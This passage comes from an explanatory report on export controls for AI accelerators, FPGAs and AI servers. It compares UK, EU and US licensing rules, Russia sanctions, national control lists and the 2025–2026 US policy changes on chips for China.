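A British or EU exporter therefore classifies the board under 3A502.i. The American classification is less certain. The chip on its own is listed, but US practice normally classifies the finished product instead of its parts, and no American entry seems to count the board's logic. An exporter can look up AMD's published classification or ask BIS for a ruling. To prevent exporters from hiding listed components in unlisted products, the British and European lists have a general rule that controls a product if its principal element is a listed component that the buyer could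 feasibly remove. This rule could have covered the VCU118 even before 3A502.i existed, so the new entry probably matters most for boards made from several smaller chips.

The low TPP is typical. The VU9P's 6,840 built-in multipliers have a TPP of only about 330, even at their top speed and widest number format. Adding multipliers built from lookup tables would still leave the total far below 1,600. FPGAs with dedicated AI circuits come closer. AMD's Versal VC1902 has 400 small AI processors next to its programmable logic that together reach 133 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, a TPP of 1,064. The American entry 3A090 names field programmable logic devices among the chips it can cover, so a faster successor could also be listed as an AI chip.

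The results for Britain and the EU are based on the lists of late 2025. Neither The Brussels Times's report on the EU's November 2026 update nor the British notice reproduced by Mr. Sanctions mentions a change to the FPGA tests, but an exporter whose board falls just below a threshold should read the new text.

### Chips for Russia

These tests all apply to unusually capable or robust parts, but the sanctions on Russia extend to much less capable ones. The schedule of "critical-industry goods" in the UK's Russia sanctions covers field programmable logic devices with between 200 and 700 input/outputs, a range that starts well below the 3A001.a.7 threshold. It also lists microprocessors with a clock speed above 25 megahertz, which ordinary desktop computers passed in the early 1990s, and flash memory chips that hold more than two megabytes.

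AMD's Artix-7 35T is a small FPGA common on boards for students and hobbyists. A board with one of these chips has 124,800 lookup-table inputs, 7% of the 3A502.i threshold. The chip has up to 250 pins, so an exporter can normally send it to most countries without a licence, but the Russian schedule covers it.

The United States, the EU, the UK and Japan also maintain a common high-priority list of the goods Russia's weapons industry wants most. The February 2024 version has 50 customs codes, and the four in the top tier are all for integrated circuits. Customs codes classify products by type, not performance, so a one-dollar chip can have the same code as a VU9P. Exporters, banks and customs officers use the list to decide which shipments to examine closely, while the bans themselves are in each government's sanctions law.

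The list covers such low-end parts because investigators found them when they took apart Russian weapons in Ukraine. *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), a report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 weapons and other military systems and identified at least 450 different foreign-made components, about 70% of them from American companies. At least 80 were subject to US export controls, which suggests that most of the rest were ordinary commercial parts. RUSI and the news agency Reuters found 31 foreign components in a Kh-101 cruise missile, including parts from Xilinx and Intel. Xilinx, now part of AMD, invented the FPGA, and Intel then owned Altera, the other large FPGA maker. The Kyiv School of Economics later counted almost 2,800 foreign components across a wider range of weapons, about 72% of them from American companies.

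These totals mix FPGAs with memory, amplifiers and other parts, so they do not show how many Western FPGAs Russia uses. They also count types of component, so a replaceable connector counts as much as the processor that steers the missile. Many of the parts in the 2022 study must have reached Russia before the invasion, when selling them was often legal. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether the new sanctions worked, though it is good evidence that Russian designers relied on Western chips.

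The quantities involved make cheap chips much harder to control than AI accelerators. If a missile needs ten small FPGAs, a thousand missiles need 10,000. If each chip is 15 millimetres square and 1.5 millimetres thick, they take up about 3.4 litres and would fit in a backpack. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes and draw more than 12 megawatts. Few companies can buy or power such a cluster, and its owner will probably want technical support from the maker. Small FPGAs are sold through distributors and resellers worldwide, and buyers can solder them to a board without the maker's help.

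Russia can also look for substitutes, since Chinese companies make small FPGAs. But a configuration file for one maker's chip will not work on another's, so engineers have to rebuild the design, lay out a new circuit board and test the guidance system again. Cutting off a cheap chip can therefore cause delays even when a similar one is available.

No performance threshold can distinguish a drone maker's order from a toy maker's, so governments increasingly focus on who is buying the goods and how they are shipped. The EU tightened its limits on dual-use exports to 15 more Russian entities on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). It delisted another organisation that had given "credible assurances" that it would not trade sensitive goods with Russia.

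On 13 May 2026, the UK introduced sanctions end-use controls for goods shipped through third countries. Skadden's *UK Introduces Sanctions End-Use Controls* (2026) attributes the change mainly to the risk that such shipments are used to evade sanctions. Foot Anstey's *Sanctions end use controls come into effect from 13 May 2026* explains that once the government has notified an exporter that particular goods are at risk of diversion, sending them without a licence is an offence. The controls can therefore apply to unlisted FPGAs bound for a country that is not under sanctions, but only if officials learn of the order before it ships.

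## Getting a licence in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The British and EU control lists describe AI servers in nearly the same words. But each government decides which countries to approve in advance and which sales to refuse, so the same sale can need different paperwork. A British company can normally send a server with eight Nvidia H100s to Singapore under a standing permission, after registering online once. A German company with the same order would normally have to apply to BAFA, the German licensing authority, and wait for an answer.

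### The 500 series

The first digit after the letter in British and European control codes shows where the control originated. A 0, as in 3A001, indicates a control agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A 1 stands for the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a 3 for the Australia Group (on chemical and biological weapons) and a 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia's veto had kept advanced chips off the Wassenaar list, so the EU started a new series with a 5.

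The Commission can update Annex I, the EU's common list, only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments". The wording is delicate because the Arrangement itself had not agreed the 500-series controls and Cyprus does not belong to it. An exporter challenging a 500-series entry in court would probably start with that wording.

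The European Commission explained in the text accompanying the new list that it aimed to have the same controls in all 27 member states at the same time. The Council and the European Parliament have two months to examine each update, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission announced the 2026 update on 14 September and published it on 19 November, so exporters had about two months' warning. This gave compliance departments time to prepare but would also have let a seller rush out an order.

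In December 2025 Britain moved PL9013, which covers advanced chips, and two related entries from its separate national list into the 500 series, where they became 17 entries. The government also added six controls that were new to Britain. It said the changes would align Great Britain with Northern Ireland and simplify compliance for businesses. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* quotes the official memorandum, which also gives the aim of avoiding "regulatory divergence" between Great Britain and Northern Ireland.

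The move also helped exporters, because a chip listed under 3A501 could qualify for GEA001, Britain's main general licence for friendly countries outside the EU. GEA001 covered only items in Annex I, so it excluded chips on the separate national list.

### Why EU law applies in Northern Ireland

To avoid customs posts on Northern Ireland's land border with Ireland, an EU member, the UK agreed that many EU laws on goods, including the dual-use regulation, would continue to apply in Northern Ireland. EU updates to that regulation therefore take effect there on the same day as in the EU, without a vote in the UK Parliament. For a month in late 2025, a company in Belfast needed a licence to export a large FPGA board that a company in Liverpool might have been able to export without one.

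Companies in Northern Ireland apply to the Export Control Joint Unit in London, which grants their licences under the EU regulation instead of the British one. They can send a listed server to Dublin without a licence, while a company in Liverpool needs one, although an open general licence normally covers the shipment.

The UK government could keep a different list for Great Britain, but any company with sites in both Great Britain and Northern Ireland would then have to classify its products twice. In both 2025 and 2026, the government instead prepared an update that closely followed the EU's.

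### The British open general licence

A British exporter should first look for an open general export licence (OGEL), which requires registration but no individual application. The main one for chips is the UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), which took effect on 25 June. It covers exports to all EU member states, the Crown Dependencies, 11 British Overseas Territories and 13 other countries: Australia, Canada, Chile, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United States and Uruguay. It does not cover exports to India or China.

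The licence covers everything in Annex I except a few exclusions, most of which are listed in Annex IIg. Britain inherited Annex IIg from the EU, and it mainly covers nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and missile parts. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 official notice on list changes mentions adding advanced chips to it. The H100 and servers containing it should therefore qualify, but a company should check the current text of Annex IIg before registering, because eligibility depends largely on that annex.

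An exporter using the licence has to:

- register in SPIRE, the government's online licensing system, before the first shipment
- put its registration reference on the customs declaration
- keep records for at least four years after the end of the calendar year of the export
- cooperate with audits and correct any failures that officials find

The licence does not cover goods sent to a customs free zone. It also does not apply if the exporter knows that the goods will travel on, unprocessed, to a country outside the permitted list, unless another licence covers the onward journey. An exporter that suspects a prohibited military or weapons use cannot rely on the licence unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied itself that the suspicion is wrong.

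This arrangement saves time on low-risk trade, but officials usually examine a shipment only after it has left. The risk is greatest for places such as Singapore, a major trading hub from which goods are often re-exported. A British seller with no reason for suspicion could lawfully ship servers to a Singaporean company that planned to resell them elsewhere. The licence requires exporters to report shipments to Singapore only if the items are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists of sensitive goods. Wassenaar never adopted 3A501 or 4A507, the entry for servers, so exporters don't have to report shipments of items under either entry.

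According to Baker McKenzie's *UK introduces new Open General Export Licence for dual-use items*, the new licence merges GEA001 with a separate licence for EU member states. The amendment due to take effect on 1 December 2026 removes GEA001 in Great Britain. Companies registered for GEA001 on that date can continue using it until 1 April 2027, according to the notice reproduced by Mr. Sanctions. The licence for EU member states ends on the same timetable. After that, a company that has not registered for the new licence could be exporting without a licence when it makes routine shipments to Oslo or Paris.

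### Applying for an individual licence

If no open general licence fits, the company applies to the Export Control Joint Unit. A standard individual export licence (SIEL) covers a stated quantity of goods for a named recipient and normally lasts two years. An open individual export licence (OIEL) suits a company with regular customers, because it allows repeated shipments to approved destinations, often for several years and without a fixed quantity.

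The applicant sends technical specifications and usually an end-user undertaking, in which the customer states who will use the server, where and for what. The Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence compare this with their own information about the customer. Because a customer can lie in the undertaking, the outcome may depend on intelligence that the exporter never sees.

Officials assess every application against the Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which ministers set out in December 2021. The eight criteria are:

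1. Britain's international obligations, including sanctions
2. human rights and humanitarian law in the destination
3. internal tensions or armed conflict there
4. regional peace and stability
5. the security of the UK and its allies
6. the destination government's conduct, such as its attitude to terrorism
7. the risk that someone will divert the goods to an undesirable user or use
8. whether the purchase suits the destination's technical and economic capacity

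National security and the risk of diversion usually matter most in deciding whether to license the export of an AI server. To judge the risk of diversion, officials consider whether the buyer can plausibly use the goods, how well its country enforces export controls, and whether engineers there might copy the technology. Human rights become important if a police force could use the server to search camera footage for faces.

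The criteria contain no formula for risk, so a chip with twice the total processing performance (TPP) is not automatically treated as twice as risky. Two companies in the same city can get different decisions on identical servers. This flexibility lets officials act on specific information about a buyer, but it makes decisions hard to predict. A company can appeal a refusal within 28 days.

The unit has long aimed to decide 70% of standard individual applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. A licence for a routine sale therefore takes about a month. An application involving a difficult buyer can take much longer, and a customer in a hurry may turn to a supplier in another country.

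British licensing statistics are a poor measure of the trade in AI chips. The 14,849 applications in 2025 covered all military and dual-use goods, and 3A501 existed in Great Britain for only the last 16 days of that year. The government publishes decisions by destination, but a licence for one server counts the same as a licence for a thousand. The refusal rate for China also leaves out companies that never apply because they expect to be refused. Officials could measure the trade better by publishing the number and total TPP of accelerators licensed for each country, without naming any customer.

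### Unlisted chips and the Chinese military

An A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992, below the threshold of 6,000 on the late-2025 control lists. A British exporter could therefore have sent one to a Chinese university without a licence, unless an end-use control applied. The military end-use control is the main safeguard against chips sold this way reaching an army.

The control originally did not cover China, because it applied only to destinations under an arms embargo and Britain did not treat China as one for this purpose. It also focused on goods for making or maintaining weapons, so a computer used for military planning could fall outside it. In May 2022 the government added China and widened the control to almost any use by armed forces, police or security services. The exceptions include ordinary consumer goods, food and medical supplies.

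The wider control applies to a sale only if officials tell the exporter that it does. This spares British companies from investigating every Chinese customer's links to the army, which are often hard to trace from abroad. But the government must learn of the sale in time, and the seller of an unlisted chip normally has no reason to report it. The Export Control Joint Unit is most likely to stop a sale when customs officers, an intelligence agency or a cautious exporter tells it about the sale.

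### How the EU licenses exports

National authorities in the EU can grant individual licences for one customer or global licences for several customers or countries, both normally valid for up to two years. The EU regulation also contains eight general authorisations that work like British open general licences.

The widest EU general export authorisation is EU001, which covers exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It applies to all of Annex I apart from a list of exclusions similar to Britain's Annex IIg. When the EU created the 500 series, it replaced Annex I but left those exclusions unchanged. New entries such as 3A501 and 4A507 therefore came under EU001, and an exporter could ship H100s to Japan or Canada without an individual application.

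EU001 does not cover Singapore, South Korea, Chile or Uruguay, all of which are on the British licence. Member states can fill such gaps with their own general authorisations. In May 2026, for example, Finland introduced one for South Korea that lets companies export after notifying the government, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *New national general authorisations facilitate exports to South Korea*. The paperwork for the same product and customer can therefore differ between member states.

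For individual decisions, the EU regulation requires authorities to consider international commitments, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk of diversion. The British criteria grew out of an earlier EU text, so the considerations largely overlap. The EU sets no common deadline, so each member state decides how long its officials may take.

Article 4 of the regulation is the EU's end-use control for unlisted goods. It covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo. A company needs a licence if its national authority informs it of such a use. If the company already knows of such a use, it must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.

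A national authority can question whether the military part of Article 4 applies to China. The regulation defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a formal Council decision or common position, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by the United Nations Security Council. The EU's embargo on China dates instead from a declaration by European leaders in 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square. Britain removed this doubt by naming China in its own law.

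Even where the military part of the EU control applies, it is narrower than the British control. It covers weapon parts and equipment for producing or testing weapons, but not every computer an army might buy. Some member states have added broader powers. Finland, for example, can require a licence for an unlisted item whose use may seriously endanger public security or Finnish national security, according to Finlex, the Finnish government's legal database.

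The Commission publishes combined licensing figures about two years late. The first full year of licences under 3A501 was 2026, so those figures will probably not appear until 2028. Until then, nobody outside the national authorities can work out how many AI accelerators the EU has licensed for China or whether some countries are more lenient than others.

### National lists and Finland's early move

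Article 9 of the regulation lets a member state control additional items for reasons of public security or human rights without waiting for the Commission. The state must notify the Commission, which publishes a compilation of the national lists. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, to which Spain, the Netherlands and Finland contributed. Spain's list includes quantum computers and surveillance systems, the Dutch list mostly covers chipmaking equipment, and Finland's covers GPUs, tensor processing units and the computers that contain them.

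Finland began controlling AI chips in September 2024, 14 months before the EU. Its entry, 3A901.c, also uses a TPP threshold of 6,000. It covers digital processing units, analogue ones, and any combination of the two that together reaches the threshold (Edilex, a Finnish legal information service, 2024), whereas the EU's 2025 entry covered only digital processing units.

Finland therefore kept its own entry when the EU's took effect. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force* tells exporters to use the EU number if both entries cover the chip, and the Finnish number if only the Finnish entry does. A start-up in Espoo that built an analogue accelerator with a TPP of 7,000 would need a Finnish licence to export it, while a competitor in Munich would not have needed one for the same kind of chip under the EU's 2025 list.

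Most dual-use goods move freely within the EU, so a seller could try to avoid the Finnish rule by sending the chip to Estonia and exporting it from there. To prevent this, Finnish law requires permission for the transfer to Estonia if the seller already knows that the chip will leave the EU, exporting it directly from Finland would need a licence, and the chip will not be processed on the way. This requirement does not apply when an Estonian dealer buys the chip for stock and later finds a customer outside the EU.

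Article 10 offers a second safeguard. Once the Commission has published one country's national list, another country can require a licence for an item on it by informing the exporter that the item may serve a use of concern. BAFA could use the Finnish entry to stop the Munich company's shipment, even though Germany's own list does not include the chip. Like the military end-use control, this works only if officials know about the sale.

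National lists let countries act quickly and test an entry before others adopt it, but they also create the differences between national rules that the 500 series was supposed to reduce. After the EU list of November 2025, Hogan Lovells expected governments to amend or repeal overlapping controls. The Netherlands adjusted its rules within ten days, while Finland's government sent parliament a bill to remove overlaps with the EU regulation only on 5 November 2026, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Export Control News*.

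### One server, three destinations

If companies in Manchester and Munich each sell a server with eight H100s, both classify it under 4A507. American re-export rules also apply to both, because the chips are American.

| Destination | Manchester company | Munich company |
|---|---|---|
| **Norway** | Open general licence | EU001 |
| **India** | Individual licence from the Export Control Joint Unit | Individual licence from BAFA |
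| **China** | Individual licence, with a higher risk of refusal | Individual licence, with a higher risk of refusal |

To export to Norway, the Manchester company registers, puts its reference on the customs declaration and ships. If it was already using GEA001, it can continue until 1 April 2027. The Munich company uses EU001 and notifies BAFA within 30 days of its first export. Neither company has to wait for an official to approve the customer. But if the Norwegian buyer says it will send the server on to Mumbai unopened, the Manchester company can no longer rely on the open licence alone.

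India belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but neither general licence covers exports to India, so both companies have to apply for a licence and explain who the customer is. An application to supply a hospital group with a data centre and a clear research plan has a good chance of approval, but one to supply a newly formed trading company with no technical staff does not, particularly if officials suspect the company of supplying Russia. The server needs about ten kilowatts of electricity and powerful cooling, so a delivery address above a shop would be an obvious warning sign.

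The Chinese sale is much harder to predict. A civilian hospital or car company could apply, and neither the British criteria nor the EU regulation automatically bans the sale. But officials would have to judge whether the buyer might share the server with the armed forces, and they have few ways to check after delivery. Neither system sets a TPP below which a civilian buyer in China can expect approval, whereas American rules do, with other conditions attached.

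The two governments could reach different conclusions about the same Chinese buyer. Britain's decision would not bind Germany, so the Manchester company might lose the order to the Munich one. EU rules partly address this problem between member states by requiring an authority, before it grants a licence, to check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical deal and, if so, to consult it. The authority can still approve the sale but has to explain why.

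### Should the EU decide on licences?

One argument for EU-level licensing is that goods move between member states without customs checks, so the most lenient authority can weaken the controls of all the others. A central office could also specialise. Very few officials in a small country will ever see an application for a large AI cluster, but an EU office might see dozens and notice that several buyers share an address. If all 27 governments shared the decision, China or the United States would also find it harder to influence it by pressuring one of them.

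The main objection to licensing at EU level is that licence decisions often depend on secret intelligence. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and their agencies may not want to share a source's report on a Chinese laboratory with 26 other governments and the Commission. National officials also know their local companies and can visit them. If a sale goes wrong, voters know which government approved it, whereas everyone might blame the EU if the decision were made there.

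The case for central licensing is stronger for AI accelerators than for most goods. Large orders are few and the products are standardised, so a common technical assessment would be fairly easy, though assessing the buyer is difficult. A sensible compromise would keep national licences but require consultation before any country approves a large accelerator order for a high-risk destination. At present, a country has to consult only after another has refused a similar deal, which is too late if a lenient country receives the first application.

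The European Commission is reviewing the whole regulation and has asked for evidence through its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. Any transfer of licensing powers would need new legislation, which the governments losing those powers would have to vote for.

### The dispute with Washington over chip equipment

In November 2026, the United States and Europe came into dispute over who controls European exports of chipmaking machines, especially those of the Dutch company ASML. ASML makes lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon. It is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the most advanced chips and has never delivered one to China, but it sells older deep ultraviolet machines there.

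The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. On 18 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had called this unacceptable between partners. The same day, Reiners (2026) warned in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that ASML could face renewed American pressure to cut its sales to China.

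Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch in opposing the US bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that draws on Politico. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany also has an industrial interest, since ASML buys its optics from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German companies.

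The American case starts with chip factories, which need tools from several countries. For some steps, only one or two companies can supply them. If ASML sells China a machine that American policy is meant to keep out, controls on the American tools used with it achieve less. American toolmakers also lose Chinese sales to foreign competitors that follow looser rules. Chinese factories can stock up while the United States negotiates with each ally.

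The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also defended the European system as effective and insisted there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). The two sides also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Congress may want to stop ASML from selling some machines to China even when it has a Dutch licence. Such sales are not leakage, so better enforcement of European rules would not resolve the disagreement over them.

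Europe has tightened those rules itself. The 500-series entry of 2025 covers deep ultraviolet machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align one layer with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. The Netherlands has also required licences for some slightly less precise ASML models since September 2024. Ten days before the ministers met, the EU added more equipment to its list, including tools for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium and for cleaning single wafers, according to AEB. These steps suggest that Europe can act without an American order, although the US government had pressed the Dutch for years before some of them.

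The Dutch position also complicates the case for licensing by the European Commission. According to Xinhua, when the Dutch government lobbied against the bill in June, it argued on grounds of national sovereignty that the Dutch should decide on Dutch exports. This argument against American control of ASML's sales applies equally to control by the Commission. In November, the Netherlands wanted the support of the whole EU without giving up the right to decide on the licences.

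## Getting a licence under United States rules

US export controls already reach as far abroad for AI chips as the MATCH Act would for ASML's machines. A dealer in London who sells a Taiwanese-made accelerator to a company in Singapore can need a licence from BIS, even if nobody involved in the sale is American. Whether the dealer needs one depends on how the chip was made, where it is going and who owns the buyer.

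### How a chip made in Taiwan comes under American law

BIS can regulate only items that are "subject to" its Export Administration Regulations. These include anything inside the United States and anything of American origin, even after repeated resale abroad.

TSMC makes most AI accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, in Taiwan, so they are foreign products. Two rules can still bring a foreign product under American law.

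The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. Only "controlled" parts count, meaning those that would need a licence if sent to the same destination on their own. If they make up more than 25% of the product's value, the whole product is subject to the regulations. For a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. If a German company builds a €100,000 laboratory instrument that contains €20,000 of controlled American chips, the chips make up 20% of its value, so the instrument is generally not subject to the regulations unless the buyer is in Iran or another destination with the 10% limit.

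The foreign direct product rule depends on the technology used to design or make a product, so it applies whatever the share of American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* contains the version for advanced chips, which has a product test and a destination test. A chip that falls under 3A090 meets the product test if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. TSMC uses machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use American software from Cadence or Synopsys. Almost every advanced accelerator from TSMC therefore meets the product test, including one designed by a start-up in Bristol.

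The destination test once limited the rule to shipments to certain countries, or to companies based in them. BIS extended the test to the whole world in a January 2025 rule and kept that scope in November 2026 when it cancelled most of that rule's other changes, according to Morrison Foerster. But an item can be subject to the regulations without needing a licence, such as an H100 going from London to a Norwegian company in Oslo.

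BIS had already used this method against the Chinese company Huawei. In 2020 it required a licence for chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. A foreign dealer who ignores BIS risks losing access to American goods, which would ruin a business that resells Nvidia hardware.

### Who owns the buyer

A London dealer may need an American licence to sell a chip even if it never leaves Britain. Since November 2023, BIS has required one for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the rule applies wherever the subsidiary itself is located. The dealer would therefore need a licence to deliver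 H100s to a data centre in Slough owned by a group based in Shenzhen. BIS reviews such applications under a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve.

The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, so registering elsewhere does not change the result. Several large Chinese technology groups have a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands but run their business from Hangzhou or Beijing. The dealer may have to trace a customer's ownership through several holding companies to find out where the group has its headquarters.

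BIS first put the parent test in section 744.23(a)(3) of the regulations. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then moved the part covering the most powerful chips, such as the H100, out of that section, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. For about a year after that, sellers had some reason to think that BIS was not enforcing the parent test for those chips either. BIS rejected that reading in guidance of 31 May 2026.

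The Entity List applies to named companies, universities and people abroad that BIS considers a risk, rather than to whole countries. A listing usually covers everything subject to the regulations, so sending a listed laboratory a small FPGA or an ordinary desktop computer can require a licence.

In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule six weeks later, until 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension", so sellers now need to check whether it is back in force. The rule rarely matters for AI accelerators, because the parent test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It matters more for weaker chips such as small FPGAs, which a listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Hungary can often buy without an American licence while the suspension lasts.

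### Which destinations need a licence

BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important for AI chips are D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). Kazakhstan is in D:1, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4, and China is in all three. In October 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips going to countries in any of these groups. It applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

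The rule of 19 November 2026 restored that list and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration released the rule on the day President Trump left for a trip that included a meeting with Xi Jinping.

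In the five added countries, a buyer needs no licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence from BIS, while a British cloud company would need one. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop diversion, because American courts and regulators can act against Microsoft more easily. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in some of the fastest-growing markets for data centres.

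A London dealer selling a server with eight H100s now has to combine two sets of rules:

| Buyer | British licence | American licence |
|---|---|---|
| **Norwegian company in Norway** | Open general licence | Not needed |
| **Chinese-owned company in Norway** | Open general licence | Needed; presumption of denial |
| **Indian company in India** | Individual licence | Not needed |
| **Singaporean company in Singapore** | Open general licence | Needed since 19 November 2026 |
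| **American-owned company in Singapore** | Open general licence | Not needed if the seller reports the sale |
| **Emirati company in the UAE** | Individual licence | Needed |
| **Chinese company in China** | Individual licence | Needed; presumption of denial |

The November changes affected the sale to the Singaporean company most. Britain still approves it in advance through its general licence, but the dealer now has to wait for a US licence. India is the reverse case, since it is in none of the three D groups but is not covered by the British general licence.

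Anyone applying for a licence, including a foreign dealer, uses BIS's online system, SNAP-R, and pays no fee. The departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the application alongside BIS. A presidential order requires them to decide within 90 days or send the case to the president, but time spent waiting for more information from the applicant doesn't count towards the 90 days.

The new country list covers chips under 3A090 and the servers that contain them. Large FPGAs under 3A001.a.7 follow an older chart, which requires a licence for China but not for Britain or most of the EU. Licence exceptions cover many sales to other friendly countries.

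### Britain and the EU member states

Britain is in Country Group A:5, a list of close American partners, and in none of the three D groups, so a British-owned company in Britain can buy H100s without an American licence. The same is true of 25 of the 27 EU member states. Malta gets the same treatment because it is in A:6, a second group of partners, and is also outside the D groups.

Cyprus is in A:6 but also in D:5, because of an old American arms embargo. The 2023 rule exempted countries in a D group that were also in A:5 or A:6, including Cyprus and Israel, from the licence requirement. The exemption probably returned with the rest of the 2023 list, but a dealer should check the current text before shipping to Cyprus.

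### The AI Diffusion Rule

For a few months in 2025, the EU faced a much deeper division under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule would have required a licence for the most powerful chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

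The rule put countries into three tiers. The top tier contained the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain and ten EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Companies based there could buy chips for use in their own countries almost without limit. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under arms embargoes, where the presumption of denial continued. Most of the world, including the other 17 EU members, was in the middle tier.

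Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million points of total processing performance (TPP) for the period to the end of 2027. At 15,832 points per H100, that came to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap. Companies that met American security standards could apply for a separate, larger allowance, and governments could negotiate a higher national cap.

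The Diffusion Rule's caps were meant to ensure that the most capable AI systems were trained in countries the US government trusted, and that smugglers could not simply move to the next unregulated country. But the caps fitted badly with the EU's single market. Under EU law, a German company can normally send a server to Poland as freely as to Bavaria, but the rule could have required an American licence for the shipment to Poland and counted it against Poland's cap. The European Commission objected at once that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

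The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date. Kharon, a trade-risk research company, reports that BIS criticised the rule for stifling innovation and damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had campaigned against the rule.

BIS announced the change in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation, so the rule legally remained in place. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether the press release was a "rule" under the law on congressional review. She put the question to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which issued its decision on 12 May 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cited that decision when describing the uncertainty facing exporters, who still had no replacement rule.

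BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release. The five countries it added to the licence list that day had all been in the rule's middle tier. BIS is therefore still concerned about diversion, but now in a handful of countries instead of more than a hundred.

### The January 2026 policy for China

While the status of the Diffusion Rule was unresolved, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to export some chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits: a TPP of 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers memory speed, which TPP does not measure.

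| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia H200** | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| **AMD MI325X** | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| **Nvidia B200** | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS named the H200 and the MI325X as examples. The MI325X is only 81 points below the TPP limit, so BIS may well have set the limit to fit that chip. The policy also requires the chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Without this condition, Nvidia could have designed half a B200 for China, with a TPP of 18,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000, and met both limits.

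A chip below the limits still needs a licence, and the application must meet several conditions. Under the first, an exporter such as Nvidia must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

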